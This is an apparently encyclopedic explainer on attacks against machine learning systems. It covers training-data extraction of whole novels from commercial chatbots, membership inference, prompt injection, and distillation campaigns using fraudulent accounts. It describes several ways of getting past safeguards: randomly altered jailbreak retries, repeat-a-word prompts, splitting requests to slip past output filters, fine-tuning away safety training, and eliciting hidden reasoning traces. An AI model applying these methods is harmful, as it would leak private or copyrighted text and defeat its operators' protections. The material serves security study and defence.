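# Security threats to machine learning systems: data theft and jailbreak attacks

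## How machine learning systems work and where they can be attacked

In machine learning, software learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A spam filter learns from thousands of emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate, and a chatbot learns from a large share of the public internet. This reliance on data gives attackers openings that ordinary software lacks. They can change the system's behaviour by altering the examples, and they may be able to recover some of the examples by questioning the finished system. Adversarial machine learning is the field that studies these attacks and the defences against them.

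Research on attacking machine learning systems grew out of work on spam. In 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed at an MIT conference that one learning spam filter could defeat another by finding innocent words that would get a message past it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the earliest attacks on training data to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against a spam filter.

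### From raw data to a working chatbot

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers inside it. These numbers are its weights: the model learns them in training, and together they determine its behaviour. Write the function as $F$, the weights as $\omega$, an input as $x$ and the desired output as $y$. Training means adjusting the weights, a little at a time, until

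$$F(\omega, x) \approx y$$

holds across the training examples, in the hope that it will also hold for inputs the model has never met. Most attacks on machine learning read or alter something in that line. An attacker may tamper with the training pairs $(x, y)$, copy $\omega$, change the $x$ that arrives once the system is in use, or collect the outputs and reason backwards from them.

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). A company building one starts by collecting text. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights could need 11 trillion tokens. No staff can read that much, so the company takes text from sources it doesn't control. Some dataset publishers distribute only a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and put new content there. A publisher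 can counter this by issuing a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of each page for the downloader to check. The hash doesn't help if the page was already malicious when the publisher recorded it. The collection may also hold things worth stealing, such as private records or licensed books.

The next stage is pre-training, in which the company runs the text through the model and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The result is a file of numbers that someone with access to the server can copy. The weights also store some specific training examples in a form that can be recovered, which is called memorisation. Many companies skip this stage and start from a model that somebody else trained, so an attack can come through the supplier. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which malicious behaviour planted in a pre-trained model persisted after the buyer trained it further.

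A freshly pre-trained model will continue almost any text, including a request for something dangerous, so the company trains it further on sample answers written by people. Other people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. A separate model learns to predict those preferences, and the company adjusts the language model's weights towards answers that score well. Safety training is the part of this process that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests or limit how it answers them. It changes what the model tends to do, but the underlying ability can remain in the weights, and attackers try to get the model to use it. Anyone who has the weights can attempt this directly by training the model a little more on examples in which it complies. The human ratings are also open to attack, since they come from a large number of people, some of whom could be hostile.

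The company can now publish the weights for anyone to download, or keep them on its own servers and sell access through an API, the interface through which customers send inputs to a hosted model and receive its outputs. It may add a safeguard classifier to a hosted model, which is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful. API customers can't access the weights, but the outputs they receive may leak training text, the hidden instructions that the operator placed ahead of the conversation, or enough of the model's skill for a competitor to imitate it. Customers can also look for wording that gets past both the safety training and the classifier.

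In the last stage, a developer builds the model into a product, such as an office assistant that searches a company's documents and reads its email. The product is vulnerable because a language model receives its instructions and its data together, as one run of text. An email is supposed to be data, but if it contains a sentence phrased as a command, nothing in the design guarantees that the model will summarise the sentence rather than obey it. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. What an attacker can steal or change at this stage depends on what the assistant can access, so an assistant that can read a mailbox can also leak the emails in it.

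An attacker can also ignore the machine learning and break into the servers. Vassilev and colleagues leave such break-ins to ordinary cybersecurity classifications, but a break-in is the most direct way to steal a model's weights.

### What an attacker knows and can touch

Researchers classify attackers by what they can see and what they can alter. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries and read the responses. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, most importantly its weights, and can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its weights, or the weights but not the training data. Query access also varies, because some APIs return only text, while others also return the probabilities the model assigned to candidate tokens,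 which give an attacker much more information per query.

An attacker can also control part of the training data without ever querying the finished model, for example by editing a web page that a crawler will later collect.

Companies guard their models' weights, but researchers still study white-box attacks, partly to test defences against the worst case. These attacks also have a practical use, because an attack developed on one model often succeeds against another. An attacker can obtain a surrogate model, which is a copy or approximation of the target, develop the attack offline with full access to the surrogate, and then try it on the real system through its API. Openly downloadable models make this easier.

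*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people working on AI in industry about how much access outsiders have to their systems. The most common arrangement, at 32.8%, let third parties only submit inputs and see outputs. Another 25.1% allowed no outside access. The model itself was public in 7.7% of cases and the training data in 6.6%. Published attacks often assumed conditions that were rare in this sample. For example, the attacks in 25 of 40 papers on copying models needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, but only about 12% of respondents set a limit in that range. Roughly 16% allowed fewer than 100 queries, and about as many set no limit.

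These figures date from the spring and summer of 2023, and the recruiters turned away people who worked only with products like ChatGPT, so the figures describe in-house industrial models better than commercial chatbots. A chatbot sold through a public API belongs, almost by definition, in the group where outsiders can send queries and read the answers. A company can also keep outsiders from accessing its final dataset even if it filled that dataset from the open web. Among respondents whose training data was closed to outsiders, 10% took more than three quarters of it from public sources.

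### Theft and tampering

Security engineers classify an attack by the property it breaks. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, and an attack on it steals data or a model. Integrity means that the system behaves as its owner intends, and an attack on it changes the behaviour. (There is also availability, which an attacker breaks by making a system too slow or too unreliable to use.)

The attacks on confidentiality are these:

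- Training-data extraction makes a model output passages of its training data word for word, or nearly so.
- Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given record, say one patient's file, was in its training data.
- Model extraction reconstructs some or all of a model's weights or behaviour from its answers.
- Unauthorised distillation trains one model on the outputs of another without the owner's permission, and the outputs are worth more to the copyist if they include reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer.

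On the side of integrity:

- Data poisoning places material in training data in order to change what a model learns.
- A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model, often by poisoning, and that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input.
- A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its safety features should prevent, and a universal jailbreak is one method that defeats the safeguards across a whole range of forbidden requests.
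- Prompt injection hides instructions in material a model reads, such as an email or web page, which the model then follows against its user's or operator's wishes.
- Evasion changes an input so that a detector misclassifies it while the input keeps its function: the malware still runs, but the antivirus product rates it harmless.

The division between attacks that steal and attacks that change a model's behaviour is useful, but the two overlap. Prompt injection changes behaviour, yet attackers often use it to steal data by getting an assistant to send out documents. Model extraction is theft, but the thief may want the copy mainly to prepare an evasion attack against the original. Stealing data and stealing a model also call for different protection. Differential privacy is a training technique that mathematically limits how much anyone can learn about a single record from the trained model,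 so it limits the success of membership inference. Vassilev and colleagues point out that it offers no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the records and not the model.

### Measuring attacks and defences

Cryptographers can prove that some ciphers are secure under stated conditions. Nobody has comparable proofs for the machine learning methods in wide use. Developers therefore adopt most defences because they appear to work in tests, and a new attack can defeat a defence that passed them.

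The attack success rate is the share of attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. A low rate can mislead, because attackers may try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. With 500 attempts it is above 99%. Interpreting a reported rate therefore requires knowing whether the testers counted single attempts or allowed many tries at the same request, and whether they adapted their methods to the defence. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations may understate what an attacker with more time, money or luck could do.

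The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that a detector or classifier wrongly flags. Even a low rate produces many errors when volume is high. If a chatbot receives a million requests a day, nearly all of them legitimate, a safeguard classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% blocks about 1,000 legitimate requests a day, or about 365,000 a year. If 100 of the day's requests are harmful and the classifier performs well, catching 95 of them, fewer than 9% of the roughly 1,095 requests it blocks that day are harmful.

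A developer can usually make a classifier stricter or more lenient by changing the score at which it blocks a request. A stricter setting blocks more attacks but also more legitimate requests from customers, so a success rate quoted without the false-positive rate is little evidence that a defence is practical. Antivirus software has the same trade-off when it scans files.

### Two public classifications

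NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, is meant to give security staff, researchers and standards writers a shared vocabulary. The 2025 edition treats predictive systems, such as spam filters, separately from generative ones, such as chatbots. For each, it classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also gives each attack type an identifier and describes the known defences and their limits. It is voluntary guidance and sets no level of acceptable risk. Two of its terms can confuse newcomers. It follows the research field in using "privacy" for what security engineers usually call confidentiality, so model theft counts as a privacy attack. It puts jailbreaks under a separate goal, "misuse", because they aim to get around the owner's restrictions on the system's outputs. A jailbreak could reasonably be classed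 as an integrity attack too, since it makes the model do what its owner trained it not to do.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of what attackers do. Like ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional hacking methods, it is organised into "tactics", which are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as reconnaissance or initial access, and "techniques", which are the means of achieving them. According to MITRE (2023), ATLAS is meant to inform analysts and developers of realistic threats, support threat assessments and internal attack exercises, help people understand how real adversaries behave, and give victims a place to report attacks. In one of its case studies, attackers deceived a foreign tax authority's face-recognition system, with losses above $77 million.

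The MITRE ATLAS catalogue has grown quickly. It had 30 techniques and 13 case studies when its website opened (MITRE, 2021), and 101 techniques in May 2026 (MITRE, 2026). Much of the recent material concerns language models and agents (systems that act on their own through software tools). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a move to monthly releases. The number of techniques is a poor measure of danger because it reflects contributors' effort as well as attackers' activity.

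The maturity grade that ATLAS now gives techniques is a better guide. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. The grade reflects the strength of the evidence, not how much harm the technique could do. Neither ATLAS nor the NIST taxonomy ranks threats by importance, as the top-ten list from OWASP, a software-security foundation, aims to do.

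## Recovering training data: books extracted from four commercial language models

A company can secure its training data and still leak some of it through the finished model. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers obtained nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a commercial model in 2025, through the same kind of API that paying customers use. They never accessed the company's stored dataset, and the model generated the text from its weights.

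### Why models memorise

Pre-training pushes a model to put a high probability on whichever token actually comes next. Its probability for a whole passage $y$ of $\ell$ tokens, given a prompt $p$, is the product of its probabilities for the single tokens:

$$q(y \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} q(y_t \mid p, y_{<t})$$

That product shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. If a model gives each correct token a 50% chance, it will write a particular 50-token passage (about 38 English words) roughly once in $10^{15}$ attempts. At 90% per token it succeeds about once in 200 attempts, and at 99% about three times in five. Reproducing a page of a novel therefore takes more than ordinary fluency. The model has to give the correct token a probability close to 100% at nearly every step, and it does so mostly for text that appeared many times in its training data.

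Repetition makes memorisation more likely because each time training reaches a passage, it adjusts the weights to make that passage slightly more probable. If the passage occurs only once, training on later text can undo much of the adjustment. Text from a famous novel recurs in pirated copies, quotations, reviews and fan sites. A model with more weights can also store specific details without getting worse at everything else. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that memorisation rose with the number of copies in the training data and the size of the model, and that longer prompts extracted more memorised text.

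Some memorising is useful. A model can't infer an embassy's phone number from general patterns of English, so it can only predict the number by storing it.

A model has memorised a passage if its weights store the text. Extracting the passage means getting the model to output it, which may be impossible even if the model has memorised it.

### From GPT-2 to whole books

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published the original extraction attack on a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-2, in 2021. Later researchers settled on a test that relies on a pre-trained model's tendency to continue any text. They give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from known training text and check whether it writes the other 50 word for word.

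The test works badly on chatbots because they are trained to answer users rather than continue their text. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues got around this by asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, which led it to output passages of training text. OpenAI hadn't published its dataset, so they compared the outputs with a large stand-in collection of text and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. The longest string they recovered was slightly over 4,000 characters.

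In 2025, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues extracted entire books, nearly word for word, from Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights Meta lets anyone download. They supplied only a short piece of each book's opening. But having the weights let them control exactly how the model chose each token, and the model had no chat training or filters to get past. A commercial API offers much less control, and the company behind it has usually tried to stop this kind of output.

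### The experiment on commercial models

Ahmed and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. In the first phase, they divided the opening sentence or two of a book, gave the model the first part, and asked it to continue. A model passed if its longest unbroken run of words matching the withheld part covered at least 60% of that part. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the plain request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a jailbreak that submits randomly altered versions of a request until one succeeds, up to 10,000 attempts.

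In the second phase, the researchers kept asking the model to continue, sometimes hundreds of times. They stopped when it refused, when it output a message that the book had ended, or when they reached the query limit. They supplied no more of the book's text, so anything that matched the book after the opening lines had to come from the model.

The study measures near-verbatim recall, the share of a book's words that the output reproduces in order and in long stretches. It counts only long stretches because two long texts in the same language share many short phrases by chance. A program first finds all the runs of words that the book and the output share. It joins runs separated by no more than two words and discards anything shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining passages across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100 words. Both joins also require the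 gap to be of similar length in the two texts.

Suppose the output matches a 1,000-word story in runs of 60, 50 and 30 words, plus isolated runs of 70 and 12. One changed word separates the 60 from the 50, and six separate the 50 from the 30. The first pass joins the 60 and the 50 into a block of 110 and drops the 12. The second pass joins the 110 to the 30, for a total of 140, and drops the 70 because it is too short. Changed words in the gaps don't count, so the score is 140 out of 1,000, or 14%, although 222 words matched. The rule excludes some genuine extraction to avoid counting coincidences.

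For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Ahmed and colleagues obtained these results from one run on each model:

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block (words) | Cost of second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

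The researchers also extracted more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of the three, only *1984* is still under US copyright. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of Harry Potter's first chapter, after about 3,200 words. Its low score is a poor measure of how much of the book it had stored, because its refusals were inconsistent and the researchers recovered more when they restarted it at the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals.

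Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. The researchers chose thirteen books, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised, so the sample favours memorised text. Extraction of one book, *The Duchess War*, failed in the first phase on all four models. A low percentage can still be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* recovered from Grok 3 came to about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1 scored zero on that book, although it wrote scenes with the right characters and events in its own words.

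Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the table to rank the four companies' safeguards. They tuned the settings separately for each model, mostly reported the best run, and used a jailbreak on only two of the four. The results do show that each model had stored substantial passages of at least one novel. As a check, the researchers also tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training data for all four models ended. Extraction failed in the first phase on every model, as one would expect if the other results came from memory.

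The tests ran from mid-August to mid-September 2025. The researchers notified the companies on 9 September and waited 90 days before publishing. When that period ended, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the commercial models released in 2026, so it is unclear how readily those models would reproduce a novel.

### How long a match has to be

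*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) is the closest to a follow-up, though it also uses older models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. The study fine-tuned each model (trained it a little further) on one writer's books, then gave it plot summaries of passages from a different book and asked for the full text. For *Life of Pi*, the study's measure of how much of the book GPT-4o reproduced rose from 4.9% before fine-tuning to 52.5% after. The highest scores for any book were 85–90%.

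These percentages are probably much too high. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that the measure counts any run of five matching words, anywhere in the book, and pools the matches from 100 outputs for every passage. The summaries also supply names, events and their order, so a capable model could produce a short matching phrase without having memorized it. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no single output matched its passage for more than 20 words in a row. After fine-tuning on synthetic stories, which was reported to produce almost no extraction, GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*.

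Cooper co-authored the book study and so has a stake in how the field measures extraction, but anyone can check these objections against the paper. He accepts its long matches, the longest of which is about 460 words, as real extraction. He also thinks it plausible that fine-tuning could reveal large amounts of memorised text. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr had earlier fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public API and recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles. So fine-tuning can extract text that safety training had stopped the model from revealing, though nobody knows how much of a typical book it extracts.

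*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often short matches occur without memorisation, using OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. The researchers took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 from entries dated after training ended, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and checked what it wrote next. With a target of 10 tokens, the model completed 7.5% of the training passages exactly, compared with about 1.8% of the new ones, so nearly a quarter of the apparent extraction rate was guessing rather than memorisation. With a target of 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one match among the new passages was text that the model had probably seen in training.

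The same approach can detect memorised text that an attacker could not practically extract. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, since it gave those passages higher probabilities than any passage from a later novel by the same author. Yet an attacker making up to 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to extract only 12.3% of the book word for word. Some passages that count as memorised have probabilities around $10^{-21}$, so reproducing one at a thousand queries a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

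### Estimating the risk for a single passage

The usual extraction test generates one output per prompt, with the model picking its most probable token at every step, so each passage is either reproduced or not. Real products pick tokens partly at random, so a passage that fails the test may still leak fairly often.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby* on an early Llama model. The exact continuation had a probability of 0.143, so it would appear about once in seven attempts, even though the model's most likely answer was worded slightly differently. Counting two close variants as well raised the chance of a near-copy to 0.358. A difference as small as a comma would matter little to a rights holder or to someone whose medical history is in the passage.

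Summing over every near-copy is impossible, because more than $10^{12}$ sequences differ from a 50-token passage in at most two tokens. Random sampling works but can need around 100,000 outputs per passage. The method in this paper keeps a short list of the most probable partial continuations, extends each by one token, prunes the list, and repeats. It then adds up the probabilities of the near-copies it found. The sum is a lower bound on the true risk, and computing it takes about as much computing as generating 20 samples. For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, allowing near-copies raised the share of extractable passages from 1.42% to 2.57%. Some passages with no measurable risk of exact copying had a better than 85% chance of a near-copy.

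All of this assumes a model that writes from left to right, but diffusion language models start with blanks and fill them in over several rounds, in any order, using the text on both sides. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, tested two of them, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. When they showed a model both ends of a passage and asked for the middle, they recovered up to three times as many exact passages as when they showed it the same amount of text from the beginning.

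More worryingly, a diffusion model can fill in the blanks if an attacker has a copy of the training documents with the personal details blacked out, as might happen after a court-ordered release. This multiplied the share of email addresses and phone numbers recovered by 2.5 to 4.5. LLaDA-8B recovered 40.5% of the email addresses, against 35.9% for a left-to-right model of similar size in the standard test, although that model did better when the attack also used the text after the gap. Wang and Asokan had fine-tuned the models for five rounds on 10,000 emails to make them memorise the text, so the percentages don't apply to text that appeared once in a model's pre-training data.

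### Membership inference and model inversion

In membership inference, the attacker already has the record, but its presence in the training data can itself be a secret. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a particular disease, learning that someone's file was in the data reveals their diagnosis.

The obvious approach is to see how well the model predicts the record, since models do better on text they trained on. But a standard legal notice is easy to predict for any model. What the attacker needs is a comparison between two possible worlds. If $s$ is the model's score on record $x$, the attacker wants to know the ratio

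$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(s \mid x \text{ was in the training data})}{p(s \mid x \text{ was not in the training data})}$$

and guesses "member" when it is large. To estimate the top and bottom of the fraction, the attacker trains many surrogate models, some with the record and some without, and looks at which group's scores the target's score resembles.

Training a surrogate model takes an afternoon for a small classifier but may be extremely expensive for a large language model, so attackers fall back on weaker comparisons. The signal is also faint, because a document seen once among trillions of tokens barely changes the weights. Membership is hard to define too, since a model trained on a lightly edited copy of a document has in effect seen the original. Researchers also need text that was definitely not in the training data. They often use recent text, but an attack can then score well just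 by recognising which text is newer. Commercial APIs make the attack harder still when they withhold the model's probabilities.

The matched comparison described by Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues works as a cautious form of membership inference. The tester scores the suspect passage alongside $N$ similar passages that the model can't have seen, and computes

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of unseen passages scoring at least as high}}{N + 1}$$

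If none of 99 unseen passages scores as high as the suspect passage, the p-value is 1/100. A tester who accepts that level will wrongly conclude that the model was trained on the suspect passage at most 1% of the time, provided the unseen passages are comparable. A failed test is inconclusive, because most training text leaves no trace this strong. The test suits a plaintiff trying to prove use of a particular work better than a spy checking thousands of patient files.

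People often confuse model inversion with extraction, which returns a particular training example. In model inversion, the attacker works backwards from a model's answers to an input that would produce them. With a face-recognition system, this might mean adjusting an image until the system assigns high confidence to its being a named employee. The result can look like the employee without matching any photograph in the training data, because it reflects what the model learned about that person in general.

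### What the defences leave open

The cheapest defence is to remove duplicates before training, which weakens the main cause of memorisation and also saves computing time. Exact copies are easy to find, but lightly edited ones are harder. The web also contains thousands of quotations from a popular novel, which no reasonable rule would treat as copies of one another. Deduplication also doesn't help with a model that is already trained.

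Output filters, which work on finished models, compare what the model is about to send with a list of protected text, or look for signs that it is reciting memorised text. Google's filter returned empty answers during the book experiments, but the researchers found settings that mostly avoided this. They also got past filters by asking for less text at a time. A filter that looks for exact matches will miss a passage with a few words changed, while a looser one will block legitimate quotation. Filters also don't remove memorised text from the weights, so they offer no protection once the weights are public. Safety training doesn't remove it either. Wang and Asokan found that their models kept what they had memorised earlier after further training on conversations.

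Differential privacy is the only one of these defences with a mathematical guarantee. A training procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible resulting models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

In words, adding or removing one record can change the probability of getting any particular model only by a limited amount. $\varepsilon$ sets that limit, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. Ignoring $\delta$, an attacker who starts with even odds on whether a record was in the data can never become more than 52% sure if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The limit is 73% at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 99.97% at $\varepsilon = 8$, which is almost no worst-case guarantee. A claim that a model has differential privacy therefore means little without the value of $\varepsilon$.

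Developers usually get the guarantee by limiting how much any one example can change the weights at each training step and then adding random noise. The noise reduces accuracy, especially on rare material, which the model has to learn from only a few examples. More data and computing can recover some of the lost accuracy.

Differential privacy's guarantee also covers only one record, which is a problem for books because the same text can appear in many. If a text appears in 100 records, the limit for all of them together uses $100\varepsilon$. A strict $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 becomes 10, and $e^{10}$ is about 22,000. Models memorise text with many copies most readily, and the protection is weakest for that text. Differential privacy therefore suits a hospital with one file per patient much better than it suits a publisher.

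### Whether a memorised text is a copy

Courts have started to consider whether weights that can reproduce a work contain a copy of it. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI in Munich in November 2024 over the lyrics of nine songs. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, and ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them when simply asked for the words of a song, without a jailbreak.

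OpenAI argued that its models learn statistical patterns and store no specific texts, that users are responsible for what they ask for, and that German copyright law's exception for text and data mining covered the training. The court ruled mostly for GEMA on 11 November 2025. *GEMA v OpenAI*, a summary by the law firm CMS, reports that the court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread across many parameters, because the model could reproduce them recognisably on request. The court also found that the mining exception didn't apply, because the training had taken in the lyrics themselves and not just abstract information about them.

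The ruling isn't final, because OpenAI appealed in early December 2025. MME (2026), a Swiss law firm, expects that the case could go from the Munich Higher Regional Court to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which already has a related Hungarian case, C-250/25, before it, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. Deutschlandfunk's *Rechtsstreit* (2026), a radio report from April, describes OpenAI's argument that the judges misunderstood the technology, because models hold no copies of their training data that a user could retrieve. Nobody could open the weights and point to a lyric, but the argument is harder to reconcile with the book experiments, in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 821 words of *Harry Potter* nearly verbatim.

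In the United States, two rulings of June 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, found that training on books can be fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. They conflict with the Munich decision less than they appear to. Ahmed and colleagues point out that both judgments remarked on the lack of compelling evidence that the models could output the plaintiffs' books. A later plaintiff could bring such evidence. The defence would presumably answer that nobody would run a jailbreak and spend $120 on a flawed copy of a novel instead of buying the paperback. That answer is weaker for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where extraction needed no jailbreak and cost $2.44. Cooper adds that the judge in *Kadrey* was open to the argument that training harms the market for books, if someone could prove the harm.

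The Munich court has since gone further in a second GEMA case, finding the music generator Suno liable to pay damages, as Rath (2026) reported in *Klage der Gema* at the end of July 2026. According to *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), in the journalists' union newsletter the Freelance, the judges compared a model's weights to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards detail and still counts as a copy. This reasoning contradicts a British ruling in Getty's case against Stability AI. The Munich judges also examined the American fair-use doctrine over some 30 pages and held that Suno's copying for training in the United States was an infringement. Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by getting around its download restrictions.

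## Copying a model's abilities: the distillation campaigns against US companies

Training-data extraction recovers text that a model learned from, but a competitor usually cares more about the model's abilities, some of which it can also copy through the API. In distillation, the competitor sends the model many tasks, saves the answers and trains its own model on them. In 2026, American AI companies and three US government agencies accused Chinese developers of doing this without permission, through thousands of fake accounts. American companies have spent heavily on guarding their weights, but CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that distillation gets around that protection because it doesn't require the weights.

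### How a student model learns from a teacher

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. In the original method, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Write $q_T$ for the teacher's probabilities and $q_S$ for the student's. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, training reduces

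$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} = -\sum_{t}\sum_{v} q_T(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log q_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. If the teacher gives 60% to "large" and 30% to "big", the student learns from a single example that both words fit.

Customers of a commercial API normally see only the token that the teacher picked, so the sum over $v$ shrinks to one term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{API}} = -\sum_{t} \log q_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

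This kind of distillation is ordinary training on the teacher model's answers instead of text that people wrote. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" is a better term for it.

The attacker first chooses prompts that target an ability the student model lacks, such as fixing bugs in a large program. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any customer might send such a prompt once, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts indicate a distillation campaign.

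Then the copyist collects the answers. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese developers have to go through resellers, who run large networks of accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. The copyist can discard bad answers, for example by running any code they contain to see if it works, and fine-tune the student on the rest.

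A teacher model can also provide the scores for a student's reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets a score for each attempt. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme for this purpose. Developers also use teacher models to write the tasks.

Safety training mostly fails to carry over because the student model learns only from the collected answers. A million answers about software contain very few refusals to help with a bioweapon.

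Most distillation is uncontroversial. AI companies distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. An early Claude Sonnet for a time outperformed the larger Opus model then on sale, and Lambert attributes much of its success to good distillation from unreleased versions of Opus. Academic groups use commercial and open models to clean up data or write training examples. The large APIs' terms of service have long forbidden using the outputs to build a competitor. Lambert recalls that American academics and open-model builders used to worry about this a lot, but he knows of no action against the smaller ones.

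### Why reasoning traces are worth more than answers

Suppose a student model trains on the question "Pens cost £2 for three; what do 18 cost?" and the answer "£12". It has one number to imitate and must infer the method. If the example also includes the steps (18 pens make six groups of three, and six times £2 is £12), the student trains on predicting each step. In a long programming task, the trace may also show the teacher model detecting a failed attempt and backtracking, which the finished program does not show.

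AI companies therefore hide the traces or show customers only a summary. Lambert thinks fear of distillation is probably why Google stopped displaying Gemini's full reasoning. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, OpenAI accused the company of using jailbreaks to get at hidden traces.

Developers copying a model have found several ways to get its reasoning traces. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it. This reasoning may differ from how Claude actually reached the answer, but a student model can learn from any steps that lead to the right result. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* describes a more systematic effort, in which one laboratory sent 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for getting the trace.

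### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Google reported a campaign of about 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models but did not name the culprit. OpenAI sent Congress a memo about distillation the same month. OpenAI and Anthropic both blamed Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) recounts.

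Anthropic published the most detail. On 23 February it said that those three companies had made over 16 million exchanges with Claude (an exchange is one request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made more than 13 million of these exchanges, concentrating on programming and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

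The US government added its own accusations on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in a memo that the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, along with jailbreaks to expose proprietary information, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. Uren (2026) discussed this claim in his security newsletter piece *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

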